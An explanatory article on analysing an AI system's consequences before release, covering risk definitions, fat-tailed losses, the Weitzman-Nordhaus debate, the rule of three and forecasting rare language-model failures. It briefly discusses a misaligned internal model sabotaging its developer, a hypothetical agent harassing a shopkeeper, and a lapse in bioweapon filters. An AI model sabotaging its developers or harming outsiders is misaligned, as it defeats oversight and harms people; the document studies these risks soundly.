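# Analysing the consequences of an AI system before release: rare disasters, costs to outsiders and effects on the whole system

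## What is consequence analysis before an AI system is released?

Consequence analysis is a reasoned account of what deploying an AI system will cause, how likely each outcome is and who will bear it. A developer or regulator writes it before the system is deployed. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether the users are paying customers or the developer's own staff.

Other industries have done this kind of work for decades. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and suggested how AI companies could use them. In a survey they cite of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment, and 94% wanted an assessment before training starts.

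Agreeing that an AI system's consequences should be analysed before release does not settle how to do it. An airliner has one job, so its maker can go through the ways it might fail, but a general-purpose AI model can do thousands of jobs, many of which its developer never had in mind. According to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

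The example agent is an invented AI system used to illustrate these ideas. It buys goods and writes messages for its customers in 10 million conversations a day. Every figure about it is fictional.

### Risk as three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which takes many of its examples from nuclear power, gives the most widely used account of what a risk analysis should contain. The analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answer to the first question is a list of scenarios, each a sequence of events that leads from a cause to a harm. Each scenario gets a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the complete list, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. A risk model, as AI researchers now use the term, is a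 worked-out version of this list, with numbers attached to the steps or outcomes of each scenario.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". Suppose the example agent orders the wrong item in one of every thousand conversations, losing $20 each time. That makes 10,000 bad orders and $200,000 in losses every day. Now suppose instead that it almost never errs, but that once in a thousand days a faulty update makes it order the wrong item in all 10 million conversations. The loss on that day is $200 million, which also averages $200,000 a day. A refunds desk can handle 10,000 bad orders a day, but the single bad day could bankrupt the company, and its suppliers would have to take back ten million parcels. The formula gives both cases the same risk, so Kaplan and Garrick held that risk is the whole curve of possible losses and their probabilities,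 not its average.

They also distinguished probability from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. A probability expresses someone's state of knowledge as a number, so it can apply to an event that happens only once, such as the release of a given AI system.

Risk also differs from hazard, which is a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to someone aboard the Queen Elizabeth. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero. Knowledge counts as a safeguard. In another of their examples, somebody in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a developer about to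 release an AI system may give an honest estimate of its risk that leaves out a hazard they don't know about.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finished analysis leaves some out, and the missing ones are the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is always incomplete, but not that nobody should build reactors, because the list of scenarios for any alternative is incomplete too. The same is true of a decision to hold back an AI system. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability, so that analysts have to argue about a number. One piece of evidence for that number is that nothing in the category has happened yet, which is worth something after years of operation but very little for an AI system that nobody has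 used.

### What a capability test leaves open

A capability test is narrower and checks whether the model can do a particular thing when someone tries to make it do so. Developers test whether a model can find security holes in software, give useful help with a biological weapon or carry out research on its own. For the example agent, a tester might check whether it can complete a purchase within a budget or write a convincing fraudulent message on request.

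Such a test is most useful when the model fails it. If the agent cannot write a convincing fraudulent message, then harm by that route does not follow, provided the testers tried hard enough. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. If the model succeeds, the test gives little indication of how much harm would follow. That depends partly on how many people would ask for such messages and how many of them could have written one anyway. Researchers use the term uplift for the increase in what a person can do, or in the harm they can cause, that comes from having the system. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. The harm also depends on filters, the bank's fraud checks and the recipient's suspicion.

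A disclosure by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks of its own systems. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, highlighted Anthropic's admission that contractors' exchanges with its models had run for eleven months without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. A blogger at rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier and that it retrospectively downgraded its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon.

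The gap did not change what the models could do, so a test of their knowledge of biology would have given the same score before and after Anthropic found it. The people doing the rating did not know that a safeguard was missing. The 133 million is a count of unfiltered conversations, not dangerous ones. To estimate how many were dangerous, an analyst would need to know who the contractors were, what they asked for and what they could have done with the answers.

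### Consequences that ordinary testing tends to miss

In ordinary testing, developers give one model a few thousand tasks and score each answer separately. This catches common mistakes that are visible in the answer itself, but it tends to miss rare disasters, harm to outsiders and effects on the whole system.

Tests can miss rare disasters. A few thousand test tasks will almost certainly not include a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, yet the example agent would produce it about once a day. This matters little if the failure is a misaddressed parcel, but it is serious if the failure empties a customer's bank account. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are rare and far worse than the typical one. When extreme events are common enough to dominate the total loss, analysts speak of a fat tail. AI can add to tail risk because a great many users may depend on copies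 of the same model. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, warned of failures that strike several high-stakes applications together. In a correlated failure, many copies or systems fail at the same time for the same reason, as with the faulty update above.

Costs to outsiders are harder to see because the user may be happy. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone outside the decision or transaction. Suppose a customer asks the example agent to get a refund, and it sends forty polite, relentless messages to a small shop until the owner gives in. The customer rates the conversation five stars, but no score includes the afternoon the owner lost. Listing everyone affected also takes work. For self-driving cars, one engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe lists pedestrians, taxi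 unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and passengers. They add that with a general-purpose model, it can be unclear who will be affected at all.

System-level effects arise when many systems, people and institutions react to one another, so testing any one component alone doesn't reveal them. Suppose millions of copies of the example agent all pick the same cheapest seller on the same morning. Each purchase is correct, but together they make the seller run out and prices jump, and rival sellers bring in software of their own to profit from the next rush. Koessler and Schuett classify such dangers as "structural" risks, separate from deliberate misuse and accidents. One of their examples is competition that pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety. Ziosi and colleagues write that most current assessments still examine isolated models, and that many serious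 harms appear only later, once other firms have built a model into their products and people use it at scale.

### What companies do in 2026

AI companies usually start from what a model can do. A company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability it considers dangerous, tests its new models against it, and commits to certain safeguards for any model that crosses it. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also have safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the European Union's AI Act.

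The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include filters on what the model reads and writes, special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. The consequences of crossing a threshold vary by company. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release", while OpenAI and Anthropic treat theirs more like a ladder, with stricter measures at each rung.

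Developers report the results in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and gives its results on tests for useful and dangerous abilities. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its systems are and why the danger is acceptable. Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026 and promises one every three to six months. In the first, Anthropic explained that it would go beyond the system cards by also examining its security and deployment safeguards. Its policy calls for an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify that risk. In some cases, the policy also provides for external review, a critique by people outside the company.

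Risk researchers complain that most of this does not measure risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on the probability of a harm. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of causing death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI capability threshold includes no such probability and often no specific harm, so it is hard to say how strong a safeguard has to be.

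They also worry about marginal risk, the extra risk a system adds to some baseline. Companies choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger rises.

The companies have a partial defence. Aviation has a long record of flights and accidents to work from, while Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that no relevant historical data exists for some AI risks, such as humans losing control of a system. Risk reports also go some way toward answering the three questions, because they cover safeguards and the remaining risk. But a report's conclusion can still rest mainly on a finding about what the model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's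 February verdict on automated research was based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the models had already maxed out most of the tests. Anthropic (2026) conceded that same month that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. An argument that a model can't do something gets weaker with each generation of models, which leaves the harder question of what follows if it can.

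Anthropic's policy is also narrow in scope. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning dangers on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so it doesn't apply to the shopkeeper with forty messages. The company leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

### Why internal use counts

A company that finishes its analysis just before the public launch may already be late. Ziosi and colleagues write that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and they count this as deployment. Some systems are never released. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, known only as Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web.

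When a company uses an AI system internally, the system has fewer users than a public product, but it may have access to far more and face weaker restrictions. It can work on the company's code, help train its successor and help run the successor's safety tests. In its policy, Anthropic considers sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It expects this possibility to arise first in systems that AI companies use heavily in-house.

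Outsiders know little about how companies decide whether to use their AI models internally. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that formal rules for internal use may be largely absent. Anthropic does have some. Its risk reports must cover an internal model if the company judges that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models already reported on. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company reaches that judgement between reports, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days start when the company makes this judgement about a model already in use, the analysis can come out after deployment.

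## What is a fat-tailed risk, and does AI carry one?

The example agent's faulty update happens once in a thousand days and costs $200 million, and those two figures are enough to work out the average daily loss. Analysts usually don't have such figures and have to average a list of past losses instead. This works well for misaddressed parcels but badly when a handful of events make up most of the total, because those events may not be on the list yet.

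### The Pareto law

The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian engineer and economist, found the pattern in Italian wealth and incomes at the end of the nineteenth century, according to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013). For losses, it gives the chance that an event costs more than some amount x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss on the list, and the tail exponent a sets how quickly bigger losses become rare. A smaller a means a fatter tail.

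Suppose the example agent's developer logs every incident that costs at least $1,000. If a = 3, one logged incident in a thousand costs more than $10,000 and one in a billion costs more than $1 million. If a = 1.1, about one in 13 costs more than $10,000 and about one in 2,000 costs more than $1 million.

The average loss is finite only if the exponent a is above 1. To see why, we can sort losses into bands of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on. When a = 1, incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about $2,300. The bands never end, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite when a is below 1, because each band adds more than the one before. When a is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the average is a·m/(a − 1), which is $1,500 for a = 3 and $11,000 for a = 1.1. The variance, which measures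 how widely losses spread around their average, depends on squared losses and is infinite unless a is above 2.

Real data mostly follow a power law like Pareto's only over a limited range of sizes, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) stresses, and there is often a cut-off at the top. Losses of money are always finite, so when the formula gives an infinite average, the real average depends on where the cut-off lies. With a = 0.7 and a high cut-off, raising the cut-off tenfold roughly doubles the average.

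The share of the total that comes from the worst events follows from the same law. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) contains the derivation for incomes, and it works the same way for losses. Set m = 1. The fraction of events larger than y is q = y^(−a), and those events carry a share y^(1−a) of the total. Eliminating y gives the share of the worst fraction q, for any a above 1:

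share = q^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Average | Variance | Share from the worst 20% of events | Share from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | finite | infinite | 45% | 10% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 58% | 22% |
| 1.16 | finite | infinite | 80% | 53% |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 86% | 66% |

The row for 1.16 is the familiar 80/20 rule. When a is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies, and in a large enough sample nearly all of the total lies in the tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of surnames in the United States, where 75% of people have one of the most common 1% of names. The paper's exponent of 1.9 describes the probability density and is one higher than the a used here. Anyone comparing published exponents has to check which kind they are.

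### What a short record does to an average

In the incident log example with a = 1.1 and a true average of $11,000, a log of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 1% of the distribution. Such logs average about $3,800, roughly a third of the true figure. More data helps, but slowly. A log of 10,000 incidents has the same 37% chance of containing none from the worst 0.01%, and such logs average about $6,200. With a = 3, 100-incident logs with none from the worst 1% still average about $1,445, against a true average of $1,500.

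When the missing event occurs, it dominates the average. If the 101st incident is a one-in-10,000 loss of $4.3 million, the average loss jumps from $3,800 to more than $46,000, and a developer who had underestimated the risk now overestimates it. The usual margin of error doesn't help, because its formula requires a finite variance.

When the tail exponent a is 1 or below, the average of the observations never settles, because the law of large numbers, which makes the average of many observations approach the true average, does not hold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) mentions the Cauchy distribution, whose tail exponent is exactly 1, as the standard classroom example.

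An analyst who knew the exponent could correct for all this, but it is hard to estimate from ordinary data. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares an exponential distribution for global warming, which has a thin tail, with a version of the Pareto distribution that has an exponent of 4/3. Pindyck set both to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming.

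| Chance of warming of at least | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Pareto (fat tail) | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The two agree at 4.5°C but differ by a factor of about 380 at 20°C. Pindyck knew of no data that would show which was right. Similarly, a developer can't tell from a log of an AI system's small incidents which estimate of the risk of a disaster is right.

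### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that not knowing the model is enough by itself to produce a fat tail. He called this result the dismal theorem.

He measures how well off people will be in the future by their consumption, C, with today's set at 1, and lets Y be the logarithm of C. If Y follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has thin tails, and the spread of the curve, s, is known, then a collapse in consumption is extremely unlikely.

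Nobody knows the spread, s. Analysts estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior knowledge, which Weitzman represents by a number k. They should then average over all the values s might have. Most of those values are modest, but a few are large, and a large s makes a collapse more likely. Averaging turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail. A Student-t with five degrees of freedom, roughly what half a dozen observations would justify, puts the chance of a fall of five units of spread at about one in 500, compared with about one in 3.5 million for the normal curve. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number of them makes it thin in the strict sense. Uncertainty about s has the same effect on distributions other than the normal curve.

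Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth. As Y falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. The growth in value outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure it.

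Weitzman didn't take it literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, at which civilisation in effect dies, and tied it to a parameter λ that works like the value of a statistical life, the figure economists use for what people will pay to lower their risk of death. In this version of the theorem, the expected value grows without limit as λ grows, however much data one has.

In an example from his paper, with η = 2, λ = 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should be willing to pay 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With λ = 100, about the figure for a single person's life, the same formula gives 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it gives 98%. The probability is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on λ, and nobody knows how to measure λ for the end of all life.

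### Nordhaus and the bounded-loss critics

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, was the theorem's most prominent critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that it holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He developed the case in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, and a 2011 article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*.

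The 2010 draft includes a simple check that an analyst can run on any risk. Suppose a regulator is setting a building rule for an earthquake zone. Planning for the worst quake in 100 years might mean allowing no houses within 100 metres of the fault. The regulator then works out the distance for the worst quake in 1,000 years, and in 10,000. If the distance hardly changes, the tail doesn't matter. If it changes but eventually settles, the tail matters but the analysis still works, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. If it goes to 200, 400, then 1,000 metres and never settles, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, and it is the only case the dismal theorem describes.

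Nordhaus argued that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected value of extra consumption infinite. The tail must be very fat, or people's aversion to risk (η) must be very high. In his simplified version, where the inverse of consumption follows a Pareto law with exponent k, the expected value is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. He also thought it absurd to assume infinitely bad outcomes. Under Weitzman's starting assumptions, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 followed by a million zeros.

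He then estimated the exponent from economic history, using changes in output per person over every ten-year period in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines of more than about 15%, the exponent was 4.2, which would require an η above 5, far higher than economists normally find. This evidence is weak, though. For declines of more than 70%, the exponent falls to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and many of the observations come from Liberia's collapse. The record also covers only 58 years, so it has the weakness described above and cannot include a catastrophe on the scale that worried Weitzman.

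Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine estimates. Weitzman had taken 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and averaged their upper 5% limits, which gave 7°C. Nordhaus replied that separate studies of one quantity should be pooled, which gives a much thinner tail. In his illustration, averaging the limits from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives 0.36, while pooling the observations gives 0.02. In his 2009 reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman said most climate scientists would regard the studies as rival models, any of which might be right. An AI developer who collects worst-case figures from several experts faces the same choice. Pooling is right if the experts are measuring the same thing with different errors, but it hides their disagreement if they differ about how AI works.

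Pindyck objected that the value of an extra unit of consumption may become very large but not infinite. If that value is capped, its expected level is finite even with a fat tail. He added that a thin tail can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat one. In his formulas with η = 2, if the value of extra consumption stops rising at 6°C of warming, its expected level is about 9 times today's for the fat tail and 11 times for the thin one. If it stops rising at 10°C, both are about 13 times today's. At 15°C, the fat tail gives 17 times and the thin tail still gives 13.

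Those figures also support Weitzman's argument, since moving the cap changes which tail looks worse. In his reply, he granted that capping the losses or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. The result is still a large number that depends on where the analyst sets the cap or cutoff. He recommended that economists keep weighing costs and benefits, but try many assumptions, trust the conclusions that hold under all of them and tell policymakers when none do.

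### Choosing when the sum is infinite

People can sometimes still choose between options when the expected loss is infinite. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that, where Weitzman's measure applies, the best amount to spend on protection is still finite. His measure is the value of the first unit saved for the future, which is infinite because, in the worst case, people would otherwise have nothing. Once they are certain to have something, the next unit is worth less, and eventually saving more costs more than it gains.

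Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepted the mathematics but questioned the word "certain". Climate policy can't guarantee the future a fixed amount of consumption, because a catastrophe may still happen. It can only make the tail thinner. He derived a condition for the expected loss to be finite, g > 1 + γ(η − 1), where g measures how fast the probability density of warming falls at high temperatures and γ how steeply damage rises with temperature. With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's own climate model, and g = 2, the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. Weitzman used 2, and Pindyck considered 2 and 3 ordinary values, so on these figures the theorem applies to the choice of policy too.

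Even then, some comparisons work. Suppose the example agent's developer has two release plans whose losses both follow a Pareto law with a = 0.9, but the second plan halves the chance of every loss. Both averages are infinite, but if both are cut off at the same ceiling, the second plan's average loss is half the first's, whatever the ceiling. The developer should prefer the second plan. If it instead had fewer small losses and a fatter tail, the ranking would switch as the ceiling rose, and the choice would depend on how large a loss the developer thinks possible. The method doesn't always give sensible advice, though. When Millner's expected loss is infinite under every policy, only spending everything on prevention can come out best.

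Millner concluded that only the objection to unlimited badness held. But he thought it raised an ethical question about how much worse a society should consider losing everything than losing nearly everything. He also showed that even if every person places a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, adding up their preferences may produce a social judgement with no limit, driven by the few people most averse to risk.

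### A precautionary rule for ruin

Some authors think that certain risks call for a rule instead of a calculation. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes that anyone who wants to take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public everywhere must first provide near-certain scientific evidence that it is safe. The rule covers only harm that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Taleb and his colleagues excluded nuclear power because they considered the damage from an accident to be local, but included genetically modified crops because modified genes can spread.

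Their argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. A company can earn back lost money, but ruin is permanent. If each new technology carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a thousand of them is 37%, and it falls further with each one added. Judging each technology by its own average outcome hides this cumulative risk.

The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next. If people learned enough from each release to halve the danger of the next, starting from one in a thousand, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 500. The total risk therefore depends largely on whether developers learn faster than their systems become more dangerous.

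Researchers also disagree about which risks qualify. Weitzman had considered modified crops five years earlier and reached nearly the opposite view. He reasoned that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature over millions of years, so a crop bred for human tastes is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. He thought a biological disaster of this kind "extremely unlikely" and a climate disaster merely "very unlikely".

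Another objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that a strict precautionary rule forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. Weitzman raised the same difficulty for his own theorem, asking how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the tails of nuclear power or of deliberately engineering the climate. The problem is acute for a powerful AI model if holding it back also delays a vaccine. Taleb and his co-authors have a partial answer, because they reserve the strict rule for global and irreversible losses, and delaying a vaccine, though terrible, seldom causes one. That answer fails if holding the model back delays a defence against that kind of loss.

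"Suspected" is the vaguest word in the rule. Unless it requires some minimum probability, the rule could forbid anything with a vanishingly small chance of catastrophe, which is the problem Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates. But setting a minimum means analysts must again estimate the probability, which the rule was meant to spare them.

### Measured losses in fields that AI could affect

Computer security is one of two areas where AI developers worry about misuse and where there are data on tails. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's identity records each data breach exposed and found a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, the average has no stable value and the total grows faster than the number of breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that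 a lognormal distribution fitted the sizes of American breaches over a decade.

The difference matters because experts disagree about what "fat" means. Weitzman called any tail fat if it falls more slowly than an exponential, which includes the lognormal. Nordhaus noted that no definition is generally accepted and that one common scheme reserves the word for power laws. A lognormal has a finite average and variance, so enough data will reveal them. Both studies counted records, and a million leaked email addresses may cost less than one stolen set of industrial designs, so neither study directly measures how large the financial losses from cyberattacks can be.

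Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, analysed 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and found that their death tolls were strongly fat-tailed. The toll can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the few worst plagues, for which historical estimates of deaths are rough.

We can't tell from either set of measurements how AI will change the losses, because almost all of the data predates capable AI. If AI doubles the number of attacks but leaves the mix of sizes unchanged, long-run damage would about double. If it gives small groups abilities that only states had, large events become more common relative to small ones, and the exponent a falls. In the table above, lowering a from 1.5 to 1.1 triples the share of losses from the worst 1% of events.

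### The missing record of AI losses

AI has no comparable data series. Weitzman's n measures the available observations, and his k measures prior knowledge. For asteroids, n is high because astronomers know the orbits and the frequency of past collisions. Weitzman thought k was fairly high for modified crops because of what biologists know about natural selection, and he judged both n and k to be low for climate change. Both are also low for a new AI model, because there are few years of relevant accident data and no settled theory of how it will fail.

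By his argument, an analyst should therefore assign AI a fat tail, but this reflects the analyst's ignorance and doesn't show that the losses will follow a power law. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen potential disasters comparable with climate change, and Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" among the events that justify attention to tails, but neither offered any data.

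The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI carries such risks. He borrows Taleb's term "black swan" for events that are unexpected, extremely consequential and easy to explain afterwards, and he expects AI to produce them because its abilities can change abruptly. When developers make a model larger or train it on more data, it can suddenly translate languages or answer bar exam questions, and Kolt argues that harms can appear in the same way. Companies also have little reason to prevent damage that spreads thinly across society, because they don't pay for it. He suggests that regulators follow five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk.

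Kolt cites several incidents as evidence. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT because many were wrong and there were too many to check. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic chemicals, and in under six hours it designed the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Automated trading has caused turmoil in financial markets. These cases show that AI can do harm in unexpected ways and on a large scale, but they give no distribution of losses. For catastrophic harm, Kolt relies on comparisons with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

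A black swan is also different from a fat tail. An analyst can foresee a severe pandemic without knowing how bad it will be, and Kolt himself cites an article on Taleb's objection to calling COVID-19 a black swan. The statistics of extreme losses help estimate the size of events already listed as scenarios. A black swan belongs in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, where there are no data to fit a curve to.

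Insurers would ordinarily build up a record of losses, but some have begun to exclude AI liability from their policies. Even without that record, a fat tail is plausible because AI failures could be correlated.

However, some AI losses can be stopped. In the climate debate, Weitzman's critics hoped that people would notice trouble and correct course, and he replied that about a fifth of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after a thousand years. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the air, but it can't recall a model once the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public.

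Weitzman accepted one exception to his theorem, which is when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. A developer can sometimes create that limit. If the example agent can spend no more than $50 per conversation, it can spend at most $500 million in a day, or about $21 million if someone can shut it down within an hour. The spending limit doesn't cap the harm from the messages the agent writes. A fraudulent message can cost its recipient any amount, and a false rumour sent to millions of people can keep doing damage after the agent is shut down.

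## How can the chance of a failure never seen in testing be estimated?

Suppose the example agent's developer runs 100,000 test conversations and the agent never empties a customer's bank account. The failure may be impossible, or just too rare to have turned up. A simple formula gives an upper limit on how common it could still be, and newer methods narrow the estimate by getting more information from each test.

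### The rule of three

If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate when every test passes.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, although it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

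For the example agent, 100,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, up to about 300 accounts could still be emptied daily. To lower that limit to one account a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of the agent's traffic, and would have to repeat them for each new version of the model.

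### Elicitation probabilities

The rule of three counts all passed tests equally, but some come closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answer to the same query can vary. One query might get a safe answer every time, while another fails once in a thousand tries and happened to pass. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such near misses are common because newly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and later safety training makes those outputs improbable without necessarily removing them.

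In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team based mainly at Anthropic used this to predict failures that had not yet happened. They defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows a given unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. One way to measure it is to ask the same query many times and count the bad answers, which is slow when the probability is one in a million. A quicker way is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular sentence gives the chance of that exact sentence, however small, without any sampling.

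The quick method covers only one wording. If the example agent could write the same fraudulent message in a hundred ways, the probability of one version gives little information about the total. Jones and colleagues used the quick method for most of their experiments and checked the approach with repeated sampling on a smaller scale.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Most of the danger comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning those most likely to produce the failure. The highest probability is likely to rise as a model receives more queries, and Jones and colleagues forecast how fast.

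The first step is to convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. This spreads probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5 and 50% gives 0.4.

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that for a large class of distributions the far end of this curve is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

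log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives −log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The inverse formula, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))), turns this score back into a probability. The quantity −log p follows a power law in n, shrinking by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

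Suppose the developer measures 1,000 queries to the example agent. The tenth riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a fraudulent message, and the riskiest has a one-in-100,000 chance. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through only these two points. From the first to the second, −log p is multiplied by 0.83, falling from 13.8 to 11.5, and the line applies the same factor at each further step.

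| Queries at least this risky | −log p | Chance of a fraudulent message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.6 | about 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.0 | about 1 in 3,000 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.7 | about 1 in 780 | forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.6 | about 1 in 260 | forecast |

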